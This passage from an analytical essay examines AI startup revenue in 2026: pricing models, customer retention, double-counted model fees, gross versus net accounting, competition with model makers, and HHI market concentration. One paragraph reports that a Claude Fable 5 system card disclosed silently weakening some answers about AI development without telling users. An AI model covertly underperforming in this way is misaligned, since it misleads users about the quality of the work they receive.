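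The buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as resolved. A person who gives up and closes the chat may look like one who got an answer. In *Sierra AI Pricing*, Fin asks who pays when a human finishes a case that the AI started, and whether Sierra grades its own performance. Fin sells a rival agent at $0.99 per resolution, so it has an interest in raising doubts about Sierra. Its own customers face the same questions, though.

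Advertising has the weakest connection to the value of the work. OpenEvidence's revenue depends on how much drugmakers will pay for doctors' attention, so an answer that prevents a serious mistake with a cheap drug may earn less than a routine answer about an expensive one. Advertising also creates a conflict of interest, because the advertisers make some of the treatments the chatbot compares. But free access helped OpenEvidence spread quickly, and advertising has so far been very profitable. Sacra cites a reported gross margin of 90%.

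### Do customers stay?

None of these companies has published a renewal rate that outsiders can check. Most of the evidence is about usage, and nearly all of it comes from the companies.

OpenEvidence says that more than half of US doctors use it every day. OpenEvidence (2026) also announced that a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers found that doctors chose it over all other AI chatbots combined. The researchers were independent, but this is the company's account of their findings. Its user numbers are also unclear, because MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) describes the same 757,000 people both as regular users and as people who signed up. The company's revenue comes from advertisers rather than doctors, and there is no public data on how many advertisers renew their campaigns.

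Harvey reports that its weekly users quadrupled in a year and that their monthly queries grew 5.5 times. Glean says more than 85% of its customers use the product in at least five departments, according to Enterprise DNA. That probably makes Glean harder to remove than a tool used by one team. But some of Glean's revenue depends on usage, so it could fall even if no customers leave.

Sierra's contracts last at least 12 months and often several years, and it bills annually in advance, according to Sources' *Sierra's revenue flex*. Taylor argues that this makes its revenue more dependable than a figure made by multiplying one good month by 12. But at least $80 million of the $100 million Sierra reported in November 2025 was less than a year old, so most of it probably hadn't yet come up for renewal. Similarly, Harvey had added about three quarters of its May 2026 revenue in the previous 13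 months.

In Madrona's survey, 77% of large companies said they reassess their AI suppliers at least every six months. A company under a one-year contract may not be able to leave that quickly, but it may already have chosen a replacement by the time the contract ends.

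## How much of this revenue is counted twice or overstated?

Suppose a company pays a startup $100 for a coding subscription, and the startup pays $50 of that to Anthropic to use its models. The startup reports $100 of revenue and Anthropic reports $50. Both figures are legitimate, but adding them together, as The Information did, gives $150, which overstates what the customer spent by $50. DigitalToday noted the same overlap in the January edition, and gave Cursor and Perplexity as examples of startups that pay such fees.

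### Taking out the double count

No public summary of the May analysis gives how much the other 32 startups pay Anthropic and OpenAI. If they passed on half of their $8.8 billion in revenue, for example, subtracting that $4.4 billion from the $80 billion total would leave $75.6 billion in customer spending.

The startups' share of this smaller total of customer spending is about 12% if it counts all $8.8 billion that customers pay them, and about 6% if it counts only the $4.4 billion they keep.

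| Assumed part passed on | Counted twice | Customers' true spending | Share by what the 32 keep | Share by what customers pay them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.2 billion | $77.8 billion | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| 50% | $4.4 billion | $75.6 billion | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 75% | $6.6 billion | $73.4 billion | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The last column hardly changes. Even if the startups passed on every dollar, customers' payments to them would be only 12.4% of the total. Double counting therefore matters much more for working out who ends up with the money than for working out whom customers pay.

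Revenue is counted twice only when one company in the table pays another. A startup's payments to Google for a model or to Amazon for servers aren't double counted, because Google and Amazon aren't in the table. A startup's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, therefore gives only an upper limit on the double counting. A startup with a 40% gross margin spends 60% of its revenue on direct costs, but some of that goes to servers and customer support.

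In its 2025 report on the state of AI, the venture capital firm Bessemer put the average gross margin at about 25% for the fastest-growing AI startups it studied and about 60% for a steadier group. Startups like the first group could easily spend half of their revenue on model fees, but those with 60% margins couldn't, because their direct costs are only 40% of revenue.

### What Cursor pays for models

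The best evidence on model fees concerns Cursor, the largest of the 32. According to Wired, Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026. 凤凰网科技's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026) relays OpenAI's estimate from the spring that the partnership would bring it more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. The Decoder puts Cursor's annualized revenue at $3 billion at the end of April. If OpenAI's estimate was right, it was receiving at least a third of what Cursor's customers paid, and Cursor also paid fees to Anthropic.

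Truell, Cursor's chief executive, played down OpenAI's importance when it announced in August that it would stop supplying his company. He wrote that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core products, replied that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that model makers bill for) doesn't measure revenue, and asked Truell to explain the 5%.

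Both men may be right. By August, Cursor's customers could use Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, neither of which was available when OpenAI made its estimate. Tokens from a large model can also cost many times more than tokens from a small one. But the 5% figure probably doesn't apply to the spring. If 5% of the traffic cost $1 billion a year, the other 95% would have cost $19 billion at the same prices, several times Cursor's revenue.

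According to Sacra, Cursor was selling below cost, and investors covered the difference. Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, according to 许's Wallstreetcn article *AI交易裂缝扩大*. The investment firm Coatue helped lead that round and, three months later, Anthropic's $30 billion round. 许 describes a loop in which Coatue's money goes to Cursor, Cursor spends it on Claude, and that spending becomes Anthropic revenue, which supports the value of Coatue's Anthropic shares.

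The loop exists but is small compared with Anthropic's sales. Even if Cursor had spent all $2.3 billion on Claude within a year, that would have been less than 6% of Anthropic's roughly $40 billion in annualized revenue in the May analysis.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor brought some of Cursor's finances into public filings. Coverage of those filings gives the $608 million in revenue after the deal closed, but not Cursor's gross margin or total model fees. The double-counted part of Cursor's revenue has probably shrunk since May, though. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a customer uses Composer, Cursor pays for servers but owes nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI.

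### Anthropic's two largest customers

A few buyers can supply a large share of an AI company's revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue. On revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, that is about $550 million each. The prospectus doesn't name them, and no one has publicly confirmed who they are.

When Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $4 billion, The Information reported that about $1.2 billion of it came from the company's two largest customers. Some investors suspected these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. 程 finds this plausible because both products offer Claude and coding is one of Claude's strongest uses, but stresses that it is only speculation.

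Cursor's size makes the guess look less likely, though still possible. Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion only toward the end of 2025. If that figure had risen in a straight line from almost nothing, Cursor would have collected about $500 million over the year. A $550 million bill from Anthropic would have exceeded that, even before Cursor paid OpenAI or its own staff. Cursor would have needed a lot of investors' money to operate that way, but it had that money.

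If GitHub Copilot was the other customer, its payments didn't add to the double counting. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a public company that the May analysis leaves out, so its Copilot revenue isn't in the total.

Anthropic has become less dependent on any one buyer since then. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together accounted for about 25%, or $8.3 billion, but the number of application startups among them isn't public.

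### Is half a reasonable assumption?

The other startups' costs suggest that half is too high an estimate for the group. OpenEvidence reportedly has a 90% gross margin, so it can pass on at most 10% of its revenue. ElevenLabs pays roughly 3% to 15% of its revenue to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined. Suno and Midjourney sell the output of their own models. Perplexity is closer to Cursor, since model fees were a large part of its spending in 2024.

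As a rough estimate, Cursor might pass on three quarters of its $2.7 billion in revenue, and the other 31 startups a quarter of their combined $6.1 billion. That comes to about $3.5 billion, or 40% of the group's revenue. The 32 startups would then keep about 7% of customers' spending. The three-quarters and one-quarter shares are guesses. But for the group to pass on half of its revenue, the other 31 would have to pass on almost 40% of theirs, which seems too much for companies with such different costs.

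The fees are much more profitable for Anthropic than reselling its models is for Cursor. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of processing customers' tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, a cost that Cursor mostly avoids by renting Claude.

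### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic and OpenAI don't keep all of their reported revenue either. MediaPost calls both companies' figures "somewhat inflated" because each shares a material amount with business partners.

Until recently, OpenAI gave Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which would be about $6.2 billion a year on the roughly $31 billion implied by the May analysis. Under renegotiated terms, the sharing continues through 2030, but MediaPost says the payments may be capped at $38 billion.

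OpenAI also pays Microsoft for servers. According to Fortune, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. That is a gross margin of 43%. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of the cost of revenue, roughly $6 billion, went to Microsoft.

Anthropic shares revenue with the cloud companies that resell its models. For example, a business can buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon keeps a cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing expense. These cuts came to only about $1.3 million in 2024 but were growing fast, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*.

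Removing these payments would slightly raise the 32 startups' share. Subtracting $6.2 billion for Microsoft and, as a guess, $2 billion for Anthropic's partners leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with about $63 billion. The startups would then have about 12% of the total. The real change would be smaller, because startups also pay partners, such as app stores that take a commission on subscriptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic record some partner sales differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would record only its $80 share. Accountants call Anthropic's method gross and OpenAI's net. Both comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who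 is responsible for delivering the product.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

This difference led to a $20 billion correction. On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion. The higher figure included partners' gross sales, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The Nasdaq stock index fell 1.25% that day, and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell 8%.

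The Information seems to have already used OpenAI's usual net method in May, so the correction doesn't take $20 billion off the May total. OpenAI told the investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter, so it must have been about $28 billion at the end of June on a net basis. The gross figure had grown by more than 70% to almost $70 billion, so it started the quarter at about $40 billion. The $31 billion in the May analysis is much closer to the net figure.

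The May analysis therefore compares a gross figure for Anthropic with a net one for OpenAI. If both companies used Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $40 billion and the total about $89 billion, and the other 32 startups' share would fall from 11% to about 10%.

The second-quarter revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI later reported is a better test of the May figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue from its amended prospectus. OpenAI's can be estimated from its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which was nearly 50% higher than the quarter before.

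| Company | Annualized revenue in the May analysis | Revenue, April to June 2026 | Quarter multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $40 billion | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| OpenAI | About $31 billion | About $6.7 billion | $27 billion |
| Both | About $71 billion | About $18.3 billion | $73 billion |

The May analysis's combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI was within 3% of the pace at which they earned revenue that quarter. Anthropic's figure was too low, which fits the earlier signs that The Information's data was a few weeks old. OpenAI's looks about $4 billion too high, perhaps partly because the published shares were rounded.

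### How annualized revenue and ARR can mislead

Most of the 32 startups are private and don't publish accounts, so their figures can't be tested this way. The figures come from executives, investors and leaks, and mix annualized revenue with annual recurring revenue.

Measuring revenue collected instead of run rate also changes the smaller companies' share. If their annualized revenue rose in a straight line from mid-2025 to the new year, and again from then to May 2026, they collected about $5 billion over the year. The same method gives about $32 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI. The smaller companies would then have about 13% of revenue collected, compared with 11% of annualized revenue. Their share is higher because annualizing overstates revenue most for the fastest-growing company, Anthropic. This estimate is rough because The Information's list of companies changed during the year.

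As a forecast, a run rate can also turn out too low, as Perplexity's May figure did.

A run rate is least reliable when it is based on an unusual month. If a startup earns $1 million a month from subscriptions and completes a single $2 million project in May, multiplying May's revenue by 12 gives $36 million. If nothing else changes, the startup will collect only $14 million over the year. ARR should leave out the project because it doesn't repeat, but no accounting rule requires a private company to leave it out.

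Trials create a similar problem. TechCrunch reported in March 2025, citing employees, that 11x, which sells AI sales agents, let customers leave one-year contracts after three months but counted the full year's value as ARR, although many left early. No public report places 11x among the 32 startups.

Some companies count much more than subscriptions in ARR. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, SpaceX's chief financial officer said its target of $100 billion in ARR by December was within reach because of cloud contracts and the pending purchase of Cursor. SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter was $7.8 billion, a pace of only $31 billion a year. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists the company's "anticipated annualized revenue run-rate" among the forecasts that investors shouldn't rely on too much.

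Usage-based pricing makes the problem worse. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that many could cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, according to Sacra, which is less than three months of sales at its third-quarter pace. The same risk applies to Cursor's and Perplexity's May figures.

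Falling prices can also reduce usage revenue. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. The payment card company Ramp, which tracks more than 70,000 US businesses, found that their spending on tokens barely grew in August and September even though they used more tokens, according to 许. Startups that resell models at the model maker's prices, as Cursor began doing in 2025, earn less per token when those prices fall, though their costs fall too.

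A seller may also choose to give up some revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. It had earned that money, but it would lose similar sales in the future if it enforced its rules.

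## Can startups keep their customers when model makers sell rival products?

Many of the other 32 startups buy models from Anthropic or OpenAI and compete with them for customers. The larger startups whose revenue figures are public still grew about as fast as those two companies between May and September 2026. But investors disagree about whether model makers or the companies that build products on their models will earn most of the long-run profit.

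### The case for model makers

A model maker has several advantages over a startup it supplies. It sees demand early, because a startup whose product is selling well buys more tokens. It sets the price of the startup's main input. And if it sells the same product itself, it pays only what the model costs to run.

For example, suppose a coding startup charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $60 in model fees. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on processing for each dollar of revenue, so the same work would cost it about $9. It could sell a similar product for $50 and have $41 left for its other costs. At that price, the startup would lose $10 on every customer.

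Paul Monasterio, who runs the insurance AI startup Kalepa, thinks Anthropic has little choice but to compete with its customers. Monasterio (2026) points out in *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over* that Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The commitments are spread over many years, but Anthropic still needs far more revenue to cover them.

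In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts. Within days, shares in software and financial companies lost an estimated $285 billion in value, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell as much as 18%. The drop reflected investors' fears and doesn't show that customers left. By June, Anthropic had released 13 industry-specific tools, starting with Claude Code, according to a count by The Information that PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*. The newest, all added in May, were Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services.

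### The case for applications

The opposing argument is that model makers also compete with one another. If several models can review a contract well enough, a startup can use whichever is cheapest, and no model maker can charge it much more than the others. The startup's customers then pay mainly for the rest of the product, such as its connection to their own files and its record of who approved what.

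Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* makes this case, noting that the best model now leads by only months and that token prices are falling fast. It also argues that most work depends on context, trust and relationships, which a more intelligent model doesn't supply. Madrona cites recent acquisitions as evidence that value is going to companies other than model makers. These include Cursor's $60 billion sale and the sale of OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers switch between models, for roughly $7 billion. Both firms invest in startups, so they have a stake in the argument.

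Monasterio takes a position between the two. He expects customers to leave startups whose product a new model could reproduce from a single prompt, and he thinks they're right to. He expects the startups that last to be those with something a model maker can't easily copy, such as private data, physical assets, or a record of reliable work in an industry where mistakes are expensive.

### What Sequoia has said

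Sequoia partner Sonya Huang argued in May 2025 that the value in AI was going to applications, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Sonya Huang on AI application layer winners, humanoid robotics timeline* (2025). She thought Harvey and Sierra were easier to defend than general-purpose products because they become part of a customer's daily work and are hard to replace. In a talk that year, her colleague Pat Grady also said he expected applications to generate the most value, as in earlier technology shifts, but warned that model makers were moving into them, according to Timewell. Product Geeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum* summarizes Sequoia's view in the same way.

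Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), about an event on 20 April 2026, gives Grady's advice to founders who build on the big labs' models. His advice includes starting from the customer's needs and exploiting the gap between what models can do and what large companies use them for. It assumes such startups can succeed, but *AI Ascent 2026* doesn't say who will take most of the value.

The Decoder and Hwang say Sequoia expects model makers to win, but neither quotes the firm. Sequoia's recent investments may explain the claim. The firm once turned down a stake in Anthropic but bought in at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Three months later it put more than $2 billion into a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026).

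Sequoia could buy Anthropic shares without believing that model makers will take most of the value, and it also led funding rounds for ElevenLabs and the finance startup Rogo early in 2026. MediaPost's reading, that Sequoia favors applications, is therefore the best supported. The firm may have changed its mind since 2025, but none of these statements shows that it has.

### Complaints about access and prices

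Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safeguards. In the card, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately weaken Fable's answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did tell users when Fable passed their requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

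Some developers worried that Anthropic would go on to restrict basic features their applications need. They suspected it wanted to keep its best technology for its own competing products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's*, which relays reporting by The Information. Martin Casado, an investor who sits on Cursor's board, had predicted in April that only model makers would eventually have access to the most powerful models.

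Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. The Decoder describes the targets as foreign adversaries and rival labs. Anthropic didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment or immediately reply to PYMNTS. After the backlash, it said it would at least notify customers when they were getting a weaker model.

The restriction could have affected Cursor, which trains its own models, but it was barely relevant to a startup that drafts legal documents. The reports contain no example of Anthropic weakening an ordinary application feature to help its own products, so the wider fear remains unconfirmed.

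Figma, which makes design software, objects to how Anthropic launched Claude Design. Anthropic asked Figma and its competitor Canva to be launch partners, then added features shortly before release that made the product compete directly with theirs. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications." PYMNTS reports that Anthropic used to warn customers about products that might compete with theirs but no longer always does.

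Startups have also lost access to models altogether:

- In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.
- On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models because of a government order, three days after releasing them publicly, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.
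- In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, though it later reversed the decision.

Only the Windsurf case was openly about keeping a model from a competitor, and the concern was more about Windsurf's expected buyer than about Windsurf. Still, a startup that relies on one supplier can lose its main input within days, whatever the reason.

Evidence of unfair pricing is weaker. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter writer robotwave in *AI Waves 13*. But Fable 5 was a new and more capable model, and the higher price did not apply to customers who stayed with Opus 4.8. Prices then fell sharply over the rest of the year.

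### Cheaper models and easier switching

In late July 2026, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by up to 80%. Anthropic's prices then fell too. 许 cites an index of what customers actually pay per million Anthropic tokens, which fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. The equivalent index for OpenAI was $0.45.

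Open-weight models are much cheaper still. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, collected data from OpenRouter on what developers buy.

| OpenRouter, paid use | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, price per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open models, price per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Closed models' share of spending | About 90% | 72% |

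The 90% for January is calculated from the other figures, which Nicolas read off a chart, so it is approximate.

At October's prices, a startup that sends a trillion tokens a year to closed models would pay $520,000. Moving half of them to open models would cut the bill by 42%, to $302,000. This works best if the startup moves simple tasks, such as sorting documents, and keeps the best closed model for difficult ones.

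Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that startup founders and software executives had moved budgets to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Some founders switched out of distrust as well as to save money, because the launch of Claude Design had convinced them that Anthropic might compete with them next.

Nicolas still thinks the model makers will keep their advantage. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in October, up from about four times in January, yet they accounted for most of the spending. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Anthropic and OpenAI typically release something new every eight weeks, so they have newer models out by the time an open one catches up.

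These numbers give both sides some support. Startups can cut their model bills and resist a price increase, but customers who want the best results still expect the newest closed model. The data probably overstates how easily most companies switch, since OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service designed for switching.

Lower model prices don't automatically make startups more profitable, because competing startups get the same savings and may pass them on to customers. Monasterio adds that falling costs make it easier for a model maker to offer the same product as a startup.

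A startup that trains its own model becomes more independent, but training is expensive. Starting with an open-weight model, as Cursor did, avoids much of that cost, but the startup then depends on companies such as Moonshot to keep releasing good models for free.

Large customers also have some bargaining power. The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. A model maker that drove away its biggest application startups would lose a lot of sales, at least until its own products made up the difference.

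### Finance as a test

Rogo and Hebbia sell AI tools to banks and investment firms, and Anthropic now competes with them directly. No public report places either startup among the 32, and both are probably too small. But they are a good test of whether startups can keep their customers, because their work overlaps so closely with Anthropic's finance products.

Rogo does work that banks usually give to junior analysts. Wallstreetcn's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* explains that its agent retrieves figures from databases the bank already pays for, such as Capital IQ and PitchBook, then works in the bank's own Excel files. If a valuation model shows negative cash flow for 2027, the agent traces the formulas back to the assumptions that changed and suggests a correction. Other agents draft the documents for selling a company and look for buyers.

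Rogo charges about $3,300 a year per user, according to Sacra's *Rogo*. It had more than 40,000 users by August 2026, which would bring in about $132 million a year at that price, but Sacra estimates its annual recurring revenue at $53 million. Many users must therefore have discounts, trials or limited accounts.

Hebbia focuses on searching and comparing large collections of private documents. It describes Rogo as a chat tool for individual analysts and its own product as a system for a whole firm, a distinction that favors Hebbia. Hebbia also sells to law firms and government agencies.

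Anthropic began selling a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025. That October it added an Excel tool and ready-made instructions for tasks such as valuing a company from its expected cash flows. With its financial agents in May 2026, Anthropic moved further into the work that Rogo does.

| Startup | End of 2025 | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogo | $15 million | $53 million | 253% |
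| Hebbia | $30 million | $48 million | 60% |

These are Sacra's estimates of annual recurring revenue. Simplify, a job site, also reports growth at Rogo, saying its revenue tripled in a year to pass $50 million in September, a month later than Sacra's estimate implies. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports growth at both Rogo and Hebbia.

Anthropic's earlier finance tools didn't stop either company from growing. The effect of the May agents is harder to judge because no revenue figures for May are public. Rogo grew from 25,000 users in February to 40,000 in August, but part of that increase came before the launch. Rogo also sells multi-year contracts, so a bank that now prefers Claude might keep paying Rogo for some time.

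Rogo's chief executive, Gabriel Stengel, argues that model makers won't do the detailed work that banks need. In a September interview relayed by Wallstreetcn, he said banks have to record exactly who saw confidential information about a deal, in case a regulator asks. They also need data rooms, secure online spaces where the two sides of an acquisition exchange documents. Stengel said $5 billion in revenue from such work would be like a penny on the pavement to Anthropic.

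That comparison is exaggerated, because five billion dollars would be about 7% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, enough to justify some effort. His point about compliance is stronger, because a bank has good reason to stay with a system its lawyers have already approved. Citi, Barclays and three other banks have also invested in Rogo, which suggests they expect to keep using it.

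Access to financial data gives Rogo less protection, because data owners such as PitchBook and LSEG supply the AI labs as well as specialized startups, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026). AlphaSense, which sells search across 500 million business documents, has much more revenue than Rogo or Hebbia. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $600 million by June, according to AlleyWatch's *AlphaSense Raises $350M as Enterprises Shift to AI-Driven Research and Decision-Making Workflows* (2026).

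Anthropic also helps Rogo find customers through its Claude Marketplace, where Rogo has been available since March. Rogo uses Claude alongside models from OpenAI and Google, which protects it if one supplier raises prices or withdraws, but all three can still sell to banks themselves.

### What growth since May supports

Cognition has had the strongest growth among the confirmed startups with comparable figures. Cognition (2026) announced on 25 September that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, twice the level reported in May. By early December, it was above $1.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition's Latest Financing Sets Valuation at $78 Billion* (2026). This growth came while Anthropic and OpenAI were selling their own coding agents.

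| Company | May 2026 | August–September 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $40 billion | $67 billion | – |
| OpenAI | About $31 billion | $40 billion | Near $50 billion, October |
| Cognition | Above $500 million | $1 billion | Above $1.4 billion, December |
| Perplexity | Above $500 million | Above $750 million | Above $1 billion, November |
| ElevenLabs | Above $500 million | $600 million | $700 million, November |

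The August–September figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are their third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The two leaders together grew about 51% after May, and the three startups grew about 57%. The difference is too small to mean much, especially since the startups' May figures are minimums. The comparison excludes Cursor because estimates of its May revenue vary too widely.

The startups' growth is good evidence against the strongest argument for the model makers, that customers will leave as soon as a model maker offers a similar product. It is weaker evidence about less successful startups, which rarely publish their revenue. Part of the new revenue also goes to the model makers as fees, so the growth doesn't show how much the startups keep.

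Anthropic's slowdown gives some support to the idea that models are interchangeable. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks one reason was that its models had become less attractive relative to competitors', particularly OpenAI's Astra. If so, customers switch when another model looks better, though those who moved to OpenAI were still buying from one of the two leaders.

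Investors are backing both Cognition and Anthropic, which sell rival coding products. Cognition's valuation tripled from $26 billion in May to $78 billion in December, or about 56 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's share price on 2 December implied a value of about $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Cognition's investors are therefore paying more for each dollar of current revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing quickly despite competition from Claude Code and Codex.

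## What does an 11% share say about concentration in the AI market?

By the measure US competition authorities use, revenue among the 34 startups is very concentrated. But the 34 aren't a market in the legal sense, because many of them don't compete with each other, and the group leaves out large sellers such as Google and Microsoft. By a much broader estimate of generative AI sales, Anthropic and OpenAI together made a little over half of sales in August 2026, and the other 32 startups made about 6%.

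### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and close to zero when there are many small companies. Because the shares are squared, large companies account for most of the total.

| Company | Share of May revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 2,500 |
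| OpenAI | 39% | 1,521 |
| Cursor | 3.4% | 12 |
| Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition | 0.6% each | 1 in total |
| Remaining 28 | 0.2% each on average | 1 in total |
| All 34 | 100% | About 4,035 |

The other 32 startups contribute only about 14 points. If they merged into one company with 11% of the revenue, the total would rise by only about 107 points. The result also doesn't depend much on how the two leaders split their 89%, since an even split would still give about 3,970.

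The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. A market split equally among five companies would have an HHI of 2,000, and one split equally among six would have 1,667. The 34 startups' HHI is about the same as that of a market split equally among two and a half companies.

The threshold comes from merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023. Both agencies said in February 2025 that they would keep the guidelines, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still treats them as current. The guidelines aren't binding law.

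They also apply to mergers, so a high HHI alone doesn't mean that anyone has broken a rule. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The companies can then present evidence to rebut the presumption.

A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If the 34 startups were a market and Anthropic had bought Cursor in May, the index would have risen by 2 × 50 × 3.4, or 340 points, well over the limit. If Anthropic had bought ElevenLabs instead, it would have risen by about 60. SpaceX's actual purchase of Cursor would have added about 4 points, even if xAI had been included with $500 million in revenue.

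The HHI has also fallen since June 2025, even though the smaller startups haven't taken share from the two leaders. In June 2025, OpenAI had about 67% of the revenue and Anthropic 20%, for an HHI of roughly 4,850. At the end of the year they had about 59% and 25%, for roughly 4,200. The small drop from there to May is within the error of the estimates, but the drop since June 2025 is clear. The HHI fell because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, and two companies of similar size produce a lower HHI than a large one and a small one with the same combined share. A business choosing between Claude and ChatGPT was therefore comparing more evenly matched suppliers in May than a year earlier.

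### Why the 34 startups aren't a market

Under the guidelines, a company's share is its share of a "relevant market", a group of products that customers could reasonably use in place of one another. One common test is whether a single company that controlled the whole group could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If it couldn't because too many customers would leave for products outside the group, the group is too narrow. The Department of Justice says a product can be as specific as one brand or one version, so a market can be very small.

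The 34 startups don't all compete in one market, because many of their customers couldn't switch to another company on the list. For example, a hospital that finds its note-taking software too expensive can't replace it with Suno, which generates music, or Devin, which writes code.

A company with a small share of the 34 companies' revenue can still be large in its own field. Cursor's revenue was about 7% of Anthropic's in the May count, but in February it was about 80% of the revenue from Claude Code, the Anthropic product it competes with most directly. An HHI for coding tools would also need figures for Codex and GitHub Copilot, and no comparable figures are public.

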